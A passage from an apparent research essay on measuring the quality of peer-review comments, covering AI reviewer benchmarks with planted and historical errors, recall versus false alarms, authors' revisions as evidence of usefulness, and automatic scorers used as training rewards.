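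In the last case, a reviewer had objected that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system offered two sample questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. The comment became more actionable, but the reviewer may not have learned anything new about the paper.

The trial doesn't show which response was typical. Correcting misunderstandings was the smaller part of the system's work, because the mistake had to be certain and the system had to quote the passage that proved it. Nearly half of its suggestions were requests for reviewers to clarify concerns about methods.

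The ICLR instructions also address reviewers who know little about a topic, the people most likely to guess when asked for detail. In one example, a reviewer calls a method insufficiently innovative but admits they aren't an expert. The model answer is to request reasons "even if you're not an expert", but to add that an uncertain reviewer should ask a question instead of alleging a weakness, so that they don't have to invent a reason.

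Reviewers' accounts suggest they mostly elaborated on what they had already written. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the tool and interviewed nine of them. Nineteen described their revisions, and the most common kind was adding explanations or examples. One reviewer lengthened their comments from about 200 words to 250 by adding "two or three sentences based on the AI's comments". Another changed some language "but not my decisions", though a third said the suggestions helped them rethink the review.

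More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, and several interviewees found the advice too generic. Of these volunteers, 57% said they had updated their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were unusually willing to follow the advice. If most reviewers added sentences without reconsidering their criticisms, any false criticisms became more detailed without being corrected.

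### More specific but less faithful reviews

Neither trial tested whether detail makes a comment more or less likely to be correct. Goldberg and colleagues added only filler to the reviews and kept the criticisms the same. Thakkar and colleagues asked reviewers for real detail, but the reviewers could also change their criticisms.

A smaller comparison did include a rating close to correctness. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had people with reviewing experience compare four reviews of each of 40 papers. A human wrote one review, and language models wrote the other three, one with an ordinary prompt, one with a revised prompt modelled on human reviews, and one with the revised prompt and access to a collection of human reviews. The annotators chose the most specific, most faithful and most constructive review of each paper. Faithfulness usually means agreement with the source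 text, here the paper.

| Review | Chosen as most specific | Chosen as most faithful | Chosen as most constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.3% | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| AI, ordinary prompt | 11.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| AI, revised prompt | 45.2% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| AI, revised prompt and human reviews | 11.9% | 14.9% | 12.4% |

Annotators usually preferred the revised AI reviews to the human ones for specificity, but preferred the human reviews for faithfulness. The revised prompt did better than the ordinary one on both qualities, so better instructions can improve both. The annotators only picked a winner, so the win rates don't show how many comments were false. The revised prompt also changed much more than the level of detail, including the criticisms themselves.

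### How to test detail and truth separately

A better experiment would take the same criticisms, true and false, and write each at two levels of detail. The reading-app paper could supply two of them:

| | General version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| True | The analysis overstates how certain the result is. | The standard errors in Table 2 treat pupils as independent, although you assigned the app by school. |
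| False | The analysis ignores how well pupils could read at the start. | The model behind Table 2 leaves out pupils' reading scores from the start of the year. |

Researchers have already used the two halves of this method, rewriting text and inserting false comments, separately. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes rewriting papers in different styles while keeping the research the same, then comparing the scores that AI reviewers give each version. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes inserting three invented weaknesses into each review, such as a claim that the authors ran no experiments, to test whether an AI meta-reviewer accepts them.

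In the combined experiment, each rater would see only one version of a criticism and say whether it is correct. Only half the raters would have the paper. The general versions would need neutral filler to match the detailed ones in length. The criticisms should include some about a paper's whole argument as well as errors in tables, or the results would apply only to faults that are easy to locate.

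Let $T_d$ and $F_d$ be the shares of detailed true and detailed false comments that raters accept as correct, and $T_g$ and $F_g$ the same shares for general comments. Detail helps raters tell true comments from false ones if

$$(T_d - F_d) - (T_g - F_g) > 0$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters without the paper accept 50% of general comments and 65% of detailed ones, whether or not they are true. The result is zero, because detail makes true and false comments more believable by the same amount. Now suppose that raters with the paper accept 60% of true comments and 45% of false ones when the comments are general, but 85% and 20% when they are detailed. The gap grows from 15 to 65 percentage points, so the result is 50 points, because the detail showed raters where to check. The two patterns would have opposite implications for a chair who has no time to open the paper.

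Such a trial is feasible. Detecting a 10-point result with 80% power would take roughly 3,100 independent judgements from raters who have the paper, or about seven from each of 458 raters, and the same again from raters who don't have it. The real number would be higher because judgements by the same person or about the same comment tend to be similar.

This would test readers, but a conference or developer also needs to know whether asking for specificity changes how often reviewers are right. The ICLR trial could help answer that if experts checked the first and final versions of the comments in both groups, without knowing which group or version each came from. They would need to rate only the comments that reviewers had changed, added or deleted, since the accuracy of the rest would be the same in both versions. Deletions matter because a reviewer who tries to make a false criticism specific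 may find that it has no basis and remove it.

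## Tests on papers with known errors

Some researchers avoid the cost and disagreements of expert checks by testing reviewers on papers with known errors. Whether a reviewer noticed a flipped sign in an equation, for example, is a factual question. The researchers count how many of the known errors the reviewer's comments identify and, ideally, how many of the other comments are false.

These tests use historical errors or ones that researchers plant. Historical errors keep the problems of real manuscripts, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes, while planted ones give researchers more control over what they test. Teo and colleagues, who plant contradictions of varying severity, add that an AI reviewer can't find a planted error by searching the web.

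### Short papers, retractions and broken claims

For a small early test reported in *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate mistake, such as a faulty inference from data. GPT-4 had nine attempts at each paper and found the mistake at least once in 7 of the 13. Liu and Shah also recorded false alarms. On a game-theory paper, GPT-4 sometimes found the real error and raised a false alarm in the same response.

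*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test using 83 papers with 91 real errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Of the errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The most common were wrong equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27). The AI reviewer lists the errors it finds, with a location and description for each. A comment counts as correct only if its location matches a known error and a second language model judges that the description matches too. All other comments count as false. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025 version), had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

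In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers by having a language model identify a paper's main claims and alter the text to undermine one of them. They discarded errors that the same model could find, leaving only hard ones. Each model being tested returned up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and scored a hit if any of them matched a passage affected by the error. GPT 5 did best of five models in late 2025, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten passages but only 9.0% with its top-ranked passage.

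### One paper, three known errors and ten comments

These rules treat specificity differently. Suppose the reading-app paper has three known errors. The standard errors in Table 2 ignore that the app was assigned by school, the abstract gives a larger gain than Table 2, and the conclusion attributes the gain to the software although the app pupils also read for twenty minutes more each day. A reviewer writes ten comments.

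| Comment | Relation to the known errors | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The standard errors in Table 2 ignore the assignment by school | Names the place and the fault | Yes |
| 2. The abstract and Table 2 give different gains | Names the place and the fault | Yes |
| 3. The conclusion goes further than the design allows | Senses the third error without explaining it | Yes |
| 4. The sentence crediting the software is wrong because the test covered only vocabulary | Quotes the right sentence but alleges the wrong fault | No |
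| 5–7. Three specific complaints about other passages | None | No |
| 8–10. Three specific complaints about other passages | None | Yes |

The scores depend on what counts as a hit and on whether anyone checks the remaining comments.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Place and fault must match, and unlisted comments count as false (as in SPOT) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| A matching passage is enough (as in FLAWS) | 3 of 3 | Not measured |
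| Place and fault must match, and an expert checks every comment | 2 of 3 | 6 of 10 |

SPOT's rule penalises the general comment on the conclusion twice, as a missed error and as a false alarm, although the comment is true and concerns the paper's worst fault. The FLAWS rule gives the hit to the false comment about vocabulary instead. This could happen often in practice, because Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers commented on the same part of a paper as a human far more often than they made the same criticism.

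If researchers measure only recall, the four false comments do not lower the reviewer's score, and twenty more would not either, at least where the number of comments is unlimited. Replacing the general comment with another specific but false one would not change either SPOT score, although the share of true comments would fall from 60% to 50%.

Tests that require a comment to identify an error and its location can't show whether specific comments are correct more often than general ones, because a general comment fails even if it is true.

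Fang and colleagues used a looser rule. They took 115 papers from an existing dataset, each with one planted error, and counted a hit if the review mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their own system did best, with a hit rate of 27%. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so a low score doesn't always mean the model overlooked the problem.

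### Higher recall in 2026

Jayaram and colleagues reported much higher scores on part of SPOT in June 2026. On 29 errors in equations and proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single pass, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 89.7%. They compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but caution that their grader was more lenient because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. o3 was also good at finding this kind of error. Its 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, but it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts.

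Other tests plant new errors in papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) altered papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. An error counted as found only if a comment quoted the altered text and explained the error. The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper in one pass.

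Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important information. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler. GPT-5.5 found 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. They tested twelve AI reviewers on these preprints and, to measure false alarms, on clean copies. One of the twelve was their own system, Skepthical, which combines several language models with code, computer algebra and a step that reads the cited papers.

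The table gives the best result in each test. The dates matter because developers replace these models within months.

| Test | Best system and date | Errors found | False comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 13 planted errors | GPT-4, May 2023 | 54% | Seen on 2 papers |
| Son and colleagues, 91 real errors | o3, April 2025 version | 21.1% | 93.9% by SPOT's rule |
| Xi and colleagues, 713 planted errors | GPT 5, late 2025 | 39.1% | Not measured |
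| Jayaram and colleagues, 29 real errors | Paper Assistant Tool, June 2026 report | 89.7% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, errors planted in 24 papers | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, June 2026 report | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak, 100 planted errors | GPT-5.5, 25 June 2026 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 177 errors in astrophysics | Skepthical, April 2026 version | 70.6% | 2.8% |
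| Zubeldia and colleagues, 180 errors in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with long instructions, July 2026 or later | 81.1% | 13.0% |

Newer models are probably better at finding planted errors, but the rise from 39% to over 70% is not a reliable measure of progress, because Xi and colleagues had removed the easy errors. Which model planted the errors also matters. GPT 5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro had written but only 30.9% of its own, which had passed a stricter filter.

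Weaker systems still miss most errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included an extra sentence telling them to verify the paper. Similarly, Liu and Shah observed in 2023 that targeted questions got more useful answers than a request to "write a review".

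### Finding more errors and raising more false alarms

A reviewer can also raise recall by writing more comments. In Litvak's test, the systems that found more errors generally wrote more comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments and found 71 errors, while Reviewer3 wrote 125 and found 30. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 wrote 704 and found 66. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct.

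*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an older study of computer code, measured both sides of this trade-off. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and language models wrote critiques with each comment attached to a quotation from the code. The contractors rated whether a critique caught the inserted bug and covered the severe problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Longer critiques tended to be better at finding problems but were also more likely to contain invented bugs or trivial complaints, even though every comment came with a quotation.

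Repeating a review can have the same effect. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 issues to find perhaps one critical error. Their tool includes a final step that merges the reports and searches the web for signs of invented claims, but they report no precision for it on SPOT.

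Later work on papers suggests the trade-off is not fixed. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 more comments, its recall rose and its precision did not fall. Zubeldia and colleagues offer a closer test because they changed a reviewer's instructions and measured both detection and false alarms.

Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the clean copies contained mistakes. They used a language model to pick out the definite claims in each review, leaving aside doubtful or debatable remarks. They then checked numerical claims with code, mathematical claims with algebra and unit-checking software, and the rest with panels of language models. They counted only clearly wrong claims as false, so reviewers were not penalized for finding a real flaw in the original preprint. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%.

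Claims about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these claims were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The rate was only 3% for what the study calls "general issues", such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. A complaint about one equation is usually very specific, so these results suggest that precision alone is not a good reason to trust a comment. But the checks were not equally strict, because software can prove an algebraic claim wrong, while a panel of language models may accept a doubtful complaint. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical claims, including Skepthical's, which may have made its false-alarm rate look too low.

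### Instructions that led to more checking

Zubeldia and colleagues tested each model with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs, with a short request and with similarly detailed instructions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the short request first, then the result for the long instructions.

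| Reviewer | Papers | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% → 53.3% | 1.0% → 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% → 61.3% | 8.7% → 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9% → 81.1% | 9.2% → 13.0% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8% → 61.0% | Fell |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34.4% → 73.3% | Fell |

Claude Code found about twice as many errors with the long instructions as with the short request, and a smaller share of its claims were false. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers, whereas with the short request it had the same tools but only read each paper and replied. This is some of the best evidence so far that demanding more of a reviewer can lead to more checking instead of more guessing. But the long instructions also told the agent what to verify, so a bare request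 to be specific might not have had the same effect.

For models without tools, the results were mixed. The false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because a reviewer can have a worse rate while giving authors fewer false claims to refute. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made fewer false claims with the long instructions (9 instead of 12), but its rate rose because it made only 69 claims instead of 131. The long instructions roughly halved the number of claims about general issues, which were rarely wrong.

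An AI reviewer may skip a check that is optional. Claude Code could download the papers that the manuscripts cited but never did so in the astrophysics runs, where it found only 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models' existing knowledge covered the literature.

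Biswas and colleagues found a similar benefit from separate checks. On their own set of planted errors, the AAAI reviewer's recall averaged 21 percentage points higher than a simpler baseline's, and each stage was best at finding the kind of error it was designed for.

### Specific false alarms in practice

False alarms matter more when authors have to read them. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and collected votes on its comments, each of which quoted a passage. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason.

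| Probable reason for the dislike | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment was false | 38.5% |
| It was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| It was trivial | 17.3% |
| It demanded unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
| The system had misread the file, or the reason was unclear | 6.7% |

The system made some false or unimportant criticisms even when it quoted a passage. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures don't show how often it was wrong.

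The false alarms in SPOT could be just as specific. In a materials-science paper, o3 flagged a contradiction because the authors called an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M optimal but used 0.2 M in their experiments. It quoted both figures correctly, but they did not conflict, because the range was for the final mixture and 0.2 M was for the acid before mixing. In a withdrawn mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only Section 3, the one part that the real error did not affect.

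### Faults these tests leave out

Most of the known errors are confined to one part of a paper. Son and colleagues kept only reports that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table, so even their historical errors exclude faults that nobody could locate that precisely. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out novelty, significance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, because these often have no clear answer to test against.

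Nguyen and colleagues planted flawed experimental designs and false causal claims as well as small changes to the mathematics. OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the experimental errors but only 47.3% of the mathematical changes. The researchers made each error by editing a passage, and a reviewer could get credit by quoting that passage. The test therefore leaves out problems that such an edit can't create, like an unimportant question or an old main idea.

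This gap favours AI reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on conference papers and found that humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as complaints about limited novelty. A reviewer that is good at finding planted errors might still miss most of what human reviewers say about a paper as a whole.

Deleting text is one way to plant a more serious fault. Suppose the pupils without the app had also read printed books for an extra twenty minutes a day. If a researcher deleted the sentence saying so, readers could no longer tell whether the software or the extra reading had raised the scores. Litvak planted errors of this kind, and all seven that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system's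 review mentioned them.

Tests that reward quotations also handle omissions poorly. Nguyen and colleagues' rule could not score a deletion, because a deletion leaves no altered text to quote. A reviewer rewarded for attaching every comment to a passage has less reason to ask what the paper leaves out.

The planted errors may not resemble natural ones either. Litvak warns that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that models plant mistakes that other models notice easily. When people checked samples of the planted errors, they judged 33 of 40 to be actual errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 110 of 118 in FLAWS.

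### Unlisted comments can be true

o3's precision on SPOT was only 6.1%, but it could not have exceeded about 29% with the number of comments o3 made. SPOT counts a comment as correct only if it matches a known error, and the published averages imply that o3 made about 315 comments on the 83 papers, which contain 91 known errors. Every other comment would have counted as wrong even if it was true.

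Son and colleagues defend the rule by noting that experts who examined the models' comments on a few papers found only one genuine error outside the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had noticed that a surface area was given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram, a 10,000-fold difference. That sample is too small to settle the matter for all 83 papers. In Kim and colleagues' study, most AI comments that matched no human comment were correct, though that study used newer models and asked them for any significant criticism.

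Planting errors in good papers doesn't remove this difficulty. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that some papers already contain real mistakes. A reviewer who finds one deserves credit but gets none if comments are scored only against a list of planted errors.

Nguyen and colleagues found indirect evidence that such comments partly reflect real weaknesses. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made an average of 22 comments on papers with poor reviews, rejections or few citations, and 16 on papers that had done well. Experts did not check the comments, so it is unclear how many of those 16 are correct, or whether the system produces comments whether or not a paper has real problems.

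## What authors revise after reading a comment

Replies to reviewers and revised papers show whether authors acted on a comment, while planted errors can show only whether a reviewer finds a fault. A comment that made the authors rerun an analysis clearly had an effect, so researchers use revision as a measure of usefulness, though it doesn't show whether the change improved the paper.

### Matching comments to edits

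Researchers first have to match comments to the edits they led to. In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) did this by hand for 196 comments on computer-science papers, choosing only comments that stated or implied a request an edit could meet. An expert compared each paper before and after review, using the authors' replies as a guide.

The authors addressed 78% of the comments. They edited the text for 43% and answered 28% only in their replies. For the other 7%, the changes did not show up in the extracted text, for example because the authors had altered a figure.

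Authors sometimes make an edit without agreeing with the reviewer. When one reviewer asked whether a study could use much less of its data for training, the authors added a sentence to say that their split was standard. Only 68% of edits directly did what the reviewer had asked. Authors who disagreed often made no edit.

Matching comments to edits is also difficult. In *Metag*, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 349 requests that authors had promised to meet, or said they had met, in accepted ICLR papers. Annotators then looked for the corresponding edits among an average of 928 differences between the early and final versions. Two annotators chose exactly the same edits only 37% of the time. Their agreement on whether a request had led to any edit at all was only fair (Cohen's kappa 0.37).

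Specific comments may seem more influential than they are because the edits they prompt are easier to identify. In *ARIES*, an expert who saw only the comments and edits scored 79 out of 100 at matching edits to comments that named a clear action, but 61 for indirect comments. If researchers miss more of the edits prompted by indirect comments, they will underestimate how useful those comments were.

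### Grading the authors' replies

*RbtAct* relies on rebuttals, the authors' written replies to reviews, instead of edits. It used GPT-5 to split the weaknesses and questions in ICLR 2024 reviews into single comments, then matched each comment with the part of the rebuttal that answered it, using labels such as "W1" where authors had copied them. This produced 75,542 pairs from 4,825 papers, and 93% of the matches were correct in a human check. GPT-5 also graded each reply by what the authors did in response to the comment, and its grades agreed with human labels 89% of the time.

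| What the authors did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a concrete revision they had made | 44.3% |
| Described a specific revision they would make | 10.0% |
| Made a vague promise to revise | 2.7% |
| Defended the paper without changing it | 41.1% |
| Deflected the comment, for example as out of scope | 1.8% |

The developers excluded comments that had no clear reply, so these shares leave out comments that authors ignored. Authors may also not have kept some of their promises. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) points out that authors can technically ignore suggestions once a conference has accepted their paper.

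The share of concrete revisions depended heavily on the topic of the comment.

| Topic | Concrete revision | Defence without change |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 60.6% | 16.4% |
| Writing | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| Experiments | 47.9% | 39.1% |
| Reproducibility | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Evaluation of results | 42.3% | 46.6% |
| Theory | 33.2% | 53.5% |
| Novelty | 32.9% | 53.3% |

Criticisms of novelty may be wrong more often than criticisms of figures, and authors may also be more reluctant to admit that their idea is old than to fix a figure. The labels don't separate these explanations, because "defence without change" covers both authors who show that a reviewer overlooked a section and authors who refuse to admit a real fault.

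### Training a model on the replies

The developers used these labels to train a small language model to write one comment on a given topic. The model first learned to imitate 13,300 human comments. It then learned from 21,822 pairs of comments, each pair about the same paper and topic, to prefer the comment that had led to more action by the authors. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

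$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the paper and topic, $y_w$ is the comment that led to more action, and $y_l$ is the other comment. $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes a comment, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this stage of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This training makes the model more likely to write comments like $y_w$ and less likely to write comments like $y_l$.

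Whether a comment is true affects this training only through the authors' replies. A comment ranks low if the authors reject it, whether they refute a false comment or refuse to accept a true one. Comparing comments on the same topic keeps the model from learning to discuss figures instead of novelty. But among comments on novelty, a request to cite one more paper may rank above the objection that the main idea is old.

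Three researchers then rated, on a 1-to-5 scale, comments on 50 papers. The "before" column is for the model that had only imitated human comments.

| Quality | Before learning from replies | After | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.28 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Specificity | 4.01 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Groundedness | 4.16 | 4.30 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 4.70 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| Helpfulness | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.47 |

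Learning from revisions produced a statistically significant gain in the actionability of the model's comments, but their helpfulness ratings hardly changed. GPT-5-chat's comments were significantly more helpful than the trained model's, although the two did not differ significantly in actionability. The gain in actionability suggests that the human comments that led to revisions were, on average, worded more actionably than the others.

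None of the five scales measures truth on its own. Groundedness comes closest, since its lowest score is for comments that are speculative, incorrect or contradicted by the paper. To get the top actionability score, a comment must give a detailed plan, including what outcome would resolve the issue, but a reviewer can write such a plan for a fault the paper doesn't have.

One of the comments the developers showcase from their trained model is a request that authors retrain an image classifier without two particular techniques, run three trials and report the results in Table 3. The developers praise the comment's clear steps and success criteria but do not discuss whether the criticism was right. They acknowledge that the model can make precise but infeasible suggestions and that they did not rigorously check its comments against the papers.

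### Demanding reviews and later citations

Another approach measures how much work a comment caused. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, studied 8,000 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2017 and 2024. They gave a language model the reviews and authors' replies from every round and had it score each comment from 1 to 10 on four scales.

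| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion strength | A cosmetic problem, such as a spelling mistake | A fatal flaw in the premise |
| Constructiveness | A dismissal with no guidance | A complete plan for repair, with examples and alternatives |
| Comment quality | Factually wrong or a clear misreading | An observation that could reshape the paper |
| Revision cost | Correcting a typo | Redesigning the study or collecting an entirely new dataset |

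Constructiveness is close to actionability. Comment quality accounts for truth at the bottom of its scale, but the model had only the correspondence, not the manuscript, so it would often have to rely on the authors' reply to identify a false comment.

The easiest comments to act on were often not the most serious. Criticisms of a paper's concepts, logic and novelty were the most severe, and quality scores followed a similar order. Yet comments on novelty were among the least constructive, and authors rebutted them most often. Suggestions to cite particular papers were the most constructive, and authors usually accepted them. Comments on methods and analysis led to the most work.

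Jiang and colleagues then averaged each paper's scores and compared the average with its citations in the three years after publication. The table shows the estimated difference in citations (strictly, in citations plus one) when a paper's average score is one point higher, after adjusting for publication year, team size and several other factors.

| Scale | Regression coefficient | Difference in citations |
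|---|---|---|
| Revision cost | 0.096 | +10% |
| Comment quality | 0.049 | +5% |
| Opinion strength | 0.038 | +4% |
| Constructiveness | −0.020 | −2%, not significant |

The association with opinion strength was clearest for criticisms of novelty, analysis and concepts. For criticisms of methods, it was close to zero.

These results do not show that demanding reviews made papers more influential, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that they did. An ambitious paper may attract both harsher criticism and more citations. The sample also contains only accepted papers. If editors accept severely criticised papers only when they seem important, severe criticism will correlate with importance among published papers, even if the criticism improved none of them.

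Citations also measure attention rather than correctness. Papers that received more constructive comments were not cited more, but for the same reasons, this doesn't show that actionable comments are useless.

### Complying with a wrong request

Authors sometimes make changes they believe are wrong. In *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline*, Bedeian (2004) surveyed 173 lead authors who had published in two management journals. Nearly 25% admitted that, to placate a referee or editor, they had made changes they felt were incorrect. He also quotes an author whose editor insisted on adding seemingly irrelevant material before accepting the article: "being a young scholar, I complied".

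The figure is a quarter of authors, not revisions, so the share of changes that authors thought wrong may be much smaller. Some authors may also have been mistaken, and the survey covers one field around 2000. But it shows that authors can revise in response to a comment they consider false. If they report the change politely, RbtAct's method will give that comment its highest grade.

Some requests can make a paper less reliable. Bedeian describes referees who ask authors to recast or drop hypotheses once the results are known. Authors who comply may present an explanation they thought of afterwards as if they had predicted the result, and they seldom tell readers. Such a request can be specific and easy to carry out, and it visibly changes the paper.

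### Correct criticism that no revision can meet

Authors may also leave a correct criticism unanswered because they can't fix the fault. Suppose the reviewer of the reading-app paper had explained the objection about the extra twenty minutes of reading. The table gives invented but plausible replies to the four comments.

| Comment | True? | Authors' reply | Grade by RbtAct's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
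| The standard errors ignore the assignment by school | Yes | We have recomputed them in Table 2 | Concrete revision |
| Table 2 ignores the starting scores | No | We now mention the adjustment in the main text too | Concrete revision |
| The extra reading time could explain the result | Yes | Schools would use the app this way, so the comparison is fair | Defence without change |
| The paper lacks the detail needed to repeat the study | No | The appendix contains the lesson plans, test and code | Defence without change |

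Each grade here covers one true comment and one false one. If the authors softened a sentence in the conclusion, the comment on reading time would also count as having prompted a concrete revision, even though the trial's flaw would remain.

How much a revision reveals about a comment's truth depends on how often authors revise after true and false comments:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{revised})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{revised})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{revised} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{revised} \mid \text{false})}$$

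Suppose that 80% of comments are true, and that authors revise after 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 89% of the comments that led to revisions are true, but so are 70% of the others. If authors revise after only 30% of criticisms of a paper's framing, whether the criticisms are true or false, then revisions don't help distinguish the true criticisms from the false ones.

None of these studies measured the two rates. Kim and colleagues' experts have already judged many human comments, so researchers could grade the authors' public replies to those comments and compare the grades with the experts' verdicts.

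Even that comparison would miss comments that mainly help the chair. If the objection about reading time leads to rejection, the review record will show only that the authors defended their paper, even if they run a better trial two years later.

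## Automatic scores and training rewards for specific comments

Authors reply long after a review is written, and only to comments they have received. Training an automated reviewer requires a score for every new comment within seconds, so developers usually use a language model to do the scoring.

### Scoring comments without the paper

Sadallah and colleagues built scorers of this kind from RevUtil. The study's main author and two recruits with doctoral training in computing each rated every comment in it. The team picked the recruits from 48 candidates because their ratings came closest to a reference set. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rated 10,000 comments, and the team trained small open models on its ratings. A conference can run such a model itself, without sending confidential material to an outside company.

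The table shows agreement as quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The last two columns come from a separate test on 100 comments.

| Scale | Annotators with each other | Best trained model with annotators | GPT-4o with annotators, comment only | GPT-4o with annotators, comment and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
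| Actionability | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Verifiability | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The annotators agreed least about grounding and specificity, mainly because they read indirect references differently. For example, they disagreed about whether authors would know which part of the paper "The method is only tested on two datasets" refers to. On this scale, the trained model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one of them. But neither the model nor the annotators had read the papers, so a fluent false comment can get full marks from both.

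Sadallah and colleagues tested whether the missing paper mattered by giving it to GPT-4o. The model's agreement with the annotators fell on every scale except verifiability, and the researchers suggest that so much irrelevant text distracted it. However, this test can't show whether the paper helps a scorer catch false comments, because the annotators didn't have it. Suppose GPT-4o had found the note under Table 2 of the reading-app paper and marked down the false comment on starting scores. The annotators would have rated that comment highly, so GPT-4o's better-informed score would have counted as a mistake.

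The correlations between the scales are another reason for caution. Helpfulness correlated at 0.82 with actionability and 0.70 with grounding and specificity, but only 0.28 with verifiability. Verifiability and actionability were almost unrelated (0.07). A developer who used the helpfulness score as a reward would mostly reward actionability and hardly reward reasons and evidence.

Two of the published examples show what such a reward would favour. One comment listed a typo, an undefined symbol and some unexplained colours in a figure, and got a 5 for actionability, grounding and helpfulness. Another said that adding a method on top of existing ones is not a significant contribution, and got a 1 on all four scales. GPT-4o and most annotators agreed on these scores.

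GPT-4o's ratings were also biased. Sadallah and colleagues examined 40 of them that were far from the annotators' majority rating. GPT-4o had often given low actionability scores to reviewers' questions and low grounding scores to comments about the paper as a whole. The small models learned from GPT-4o's ratings, so they may have the same biases.

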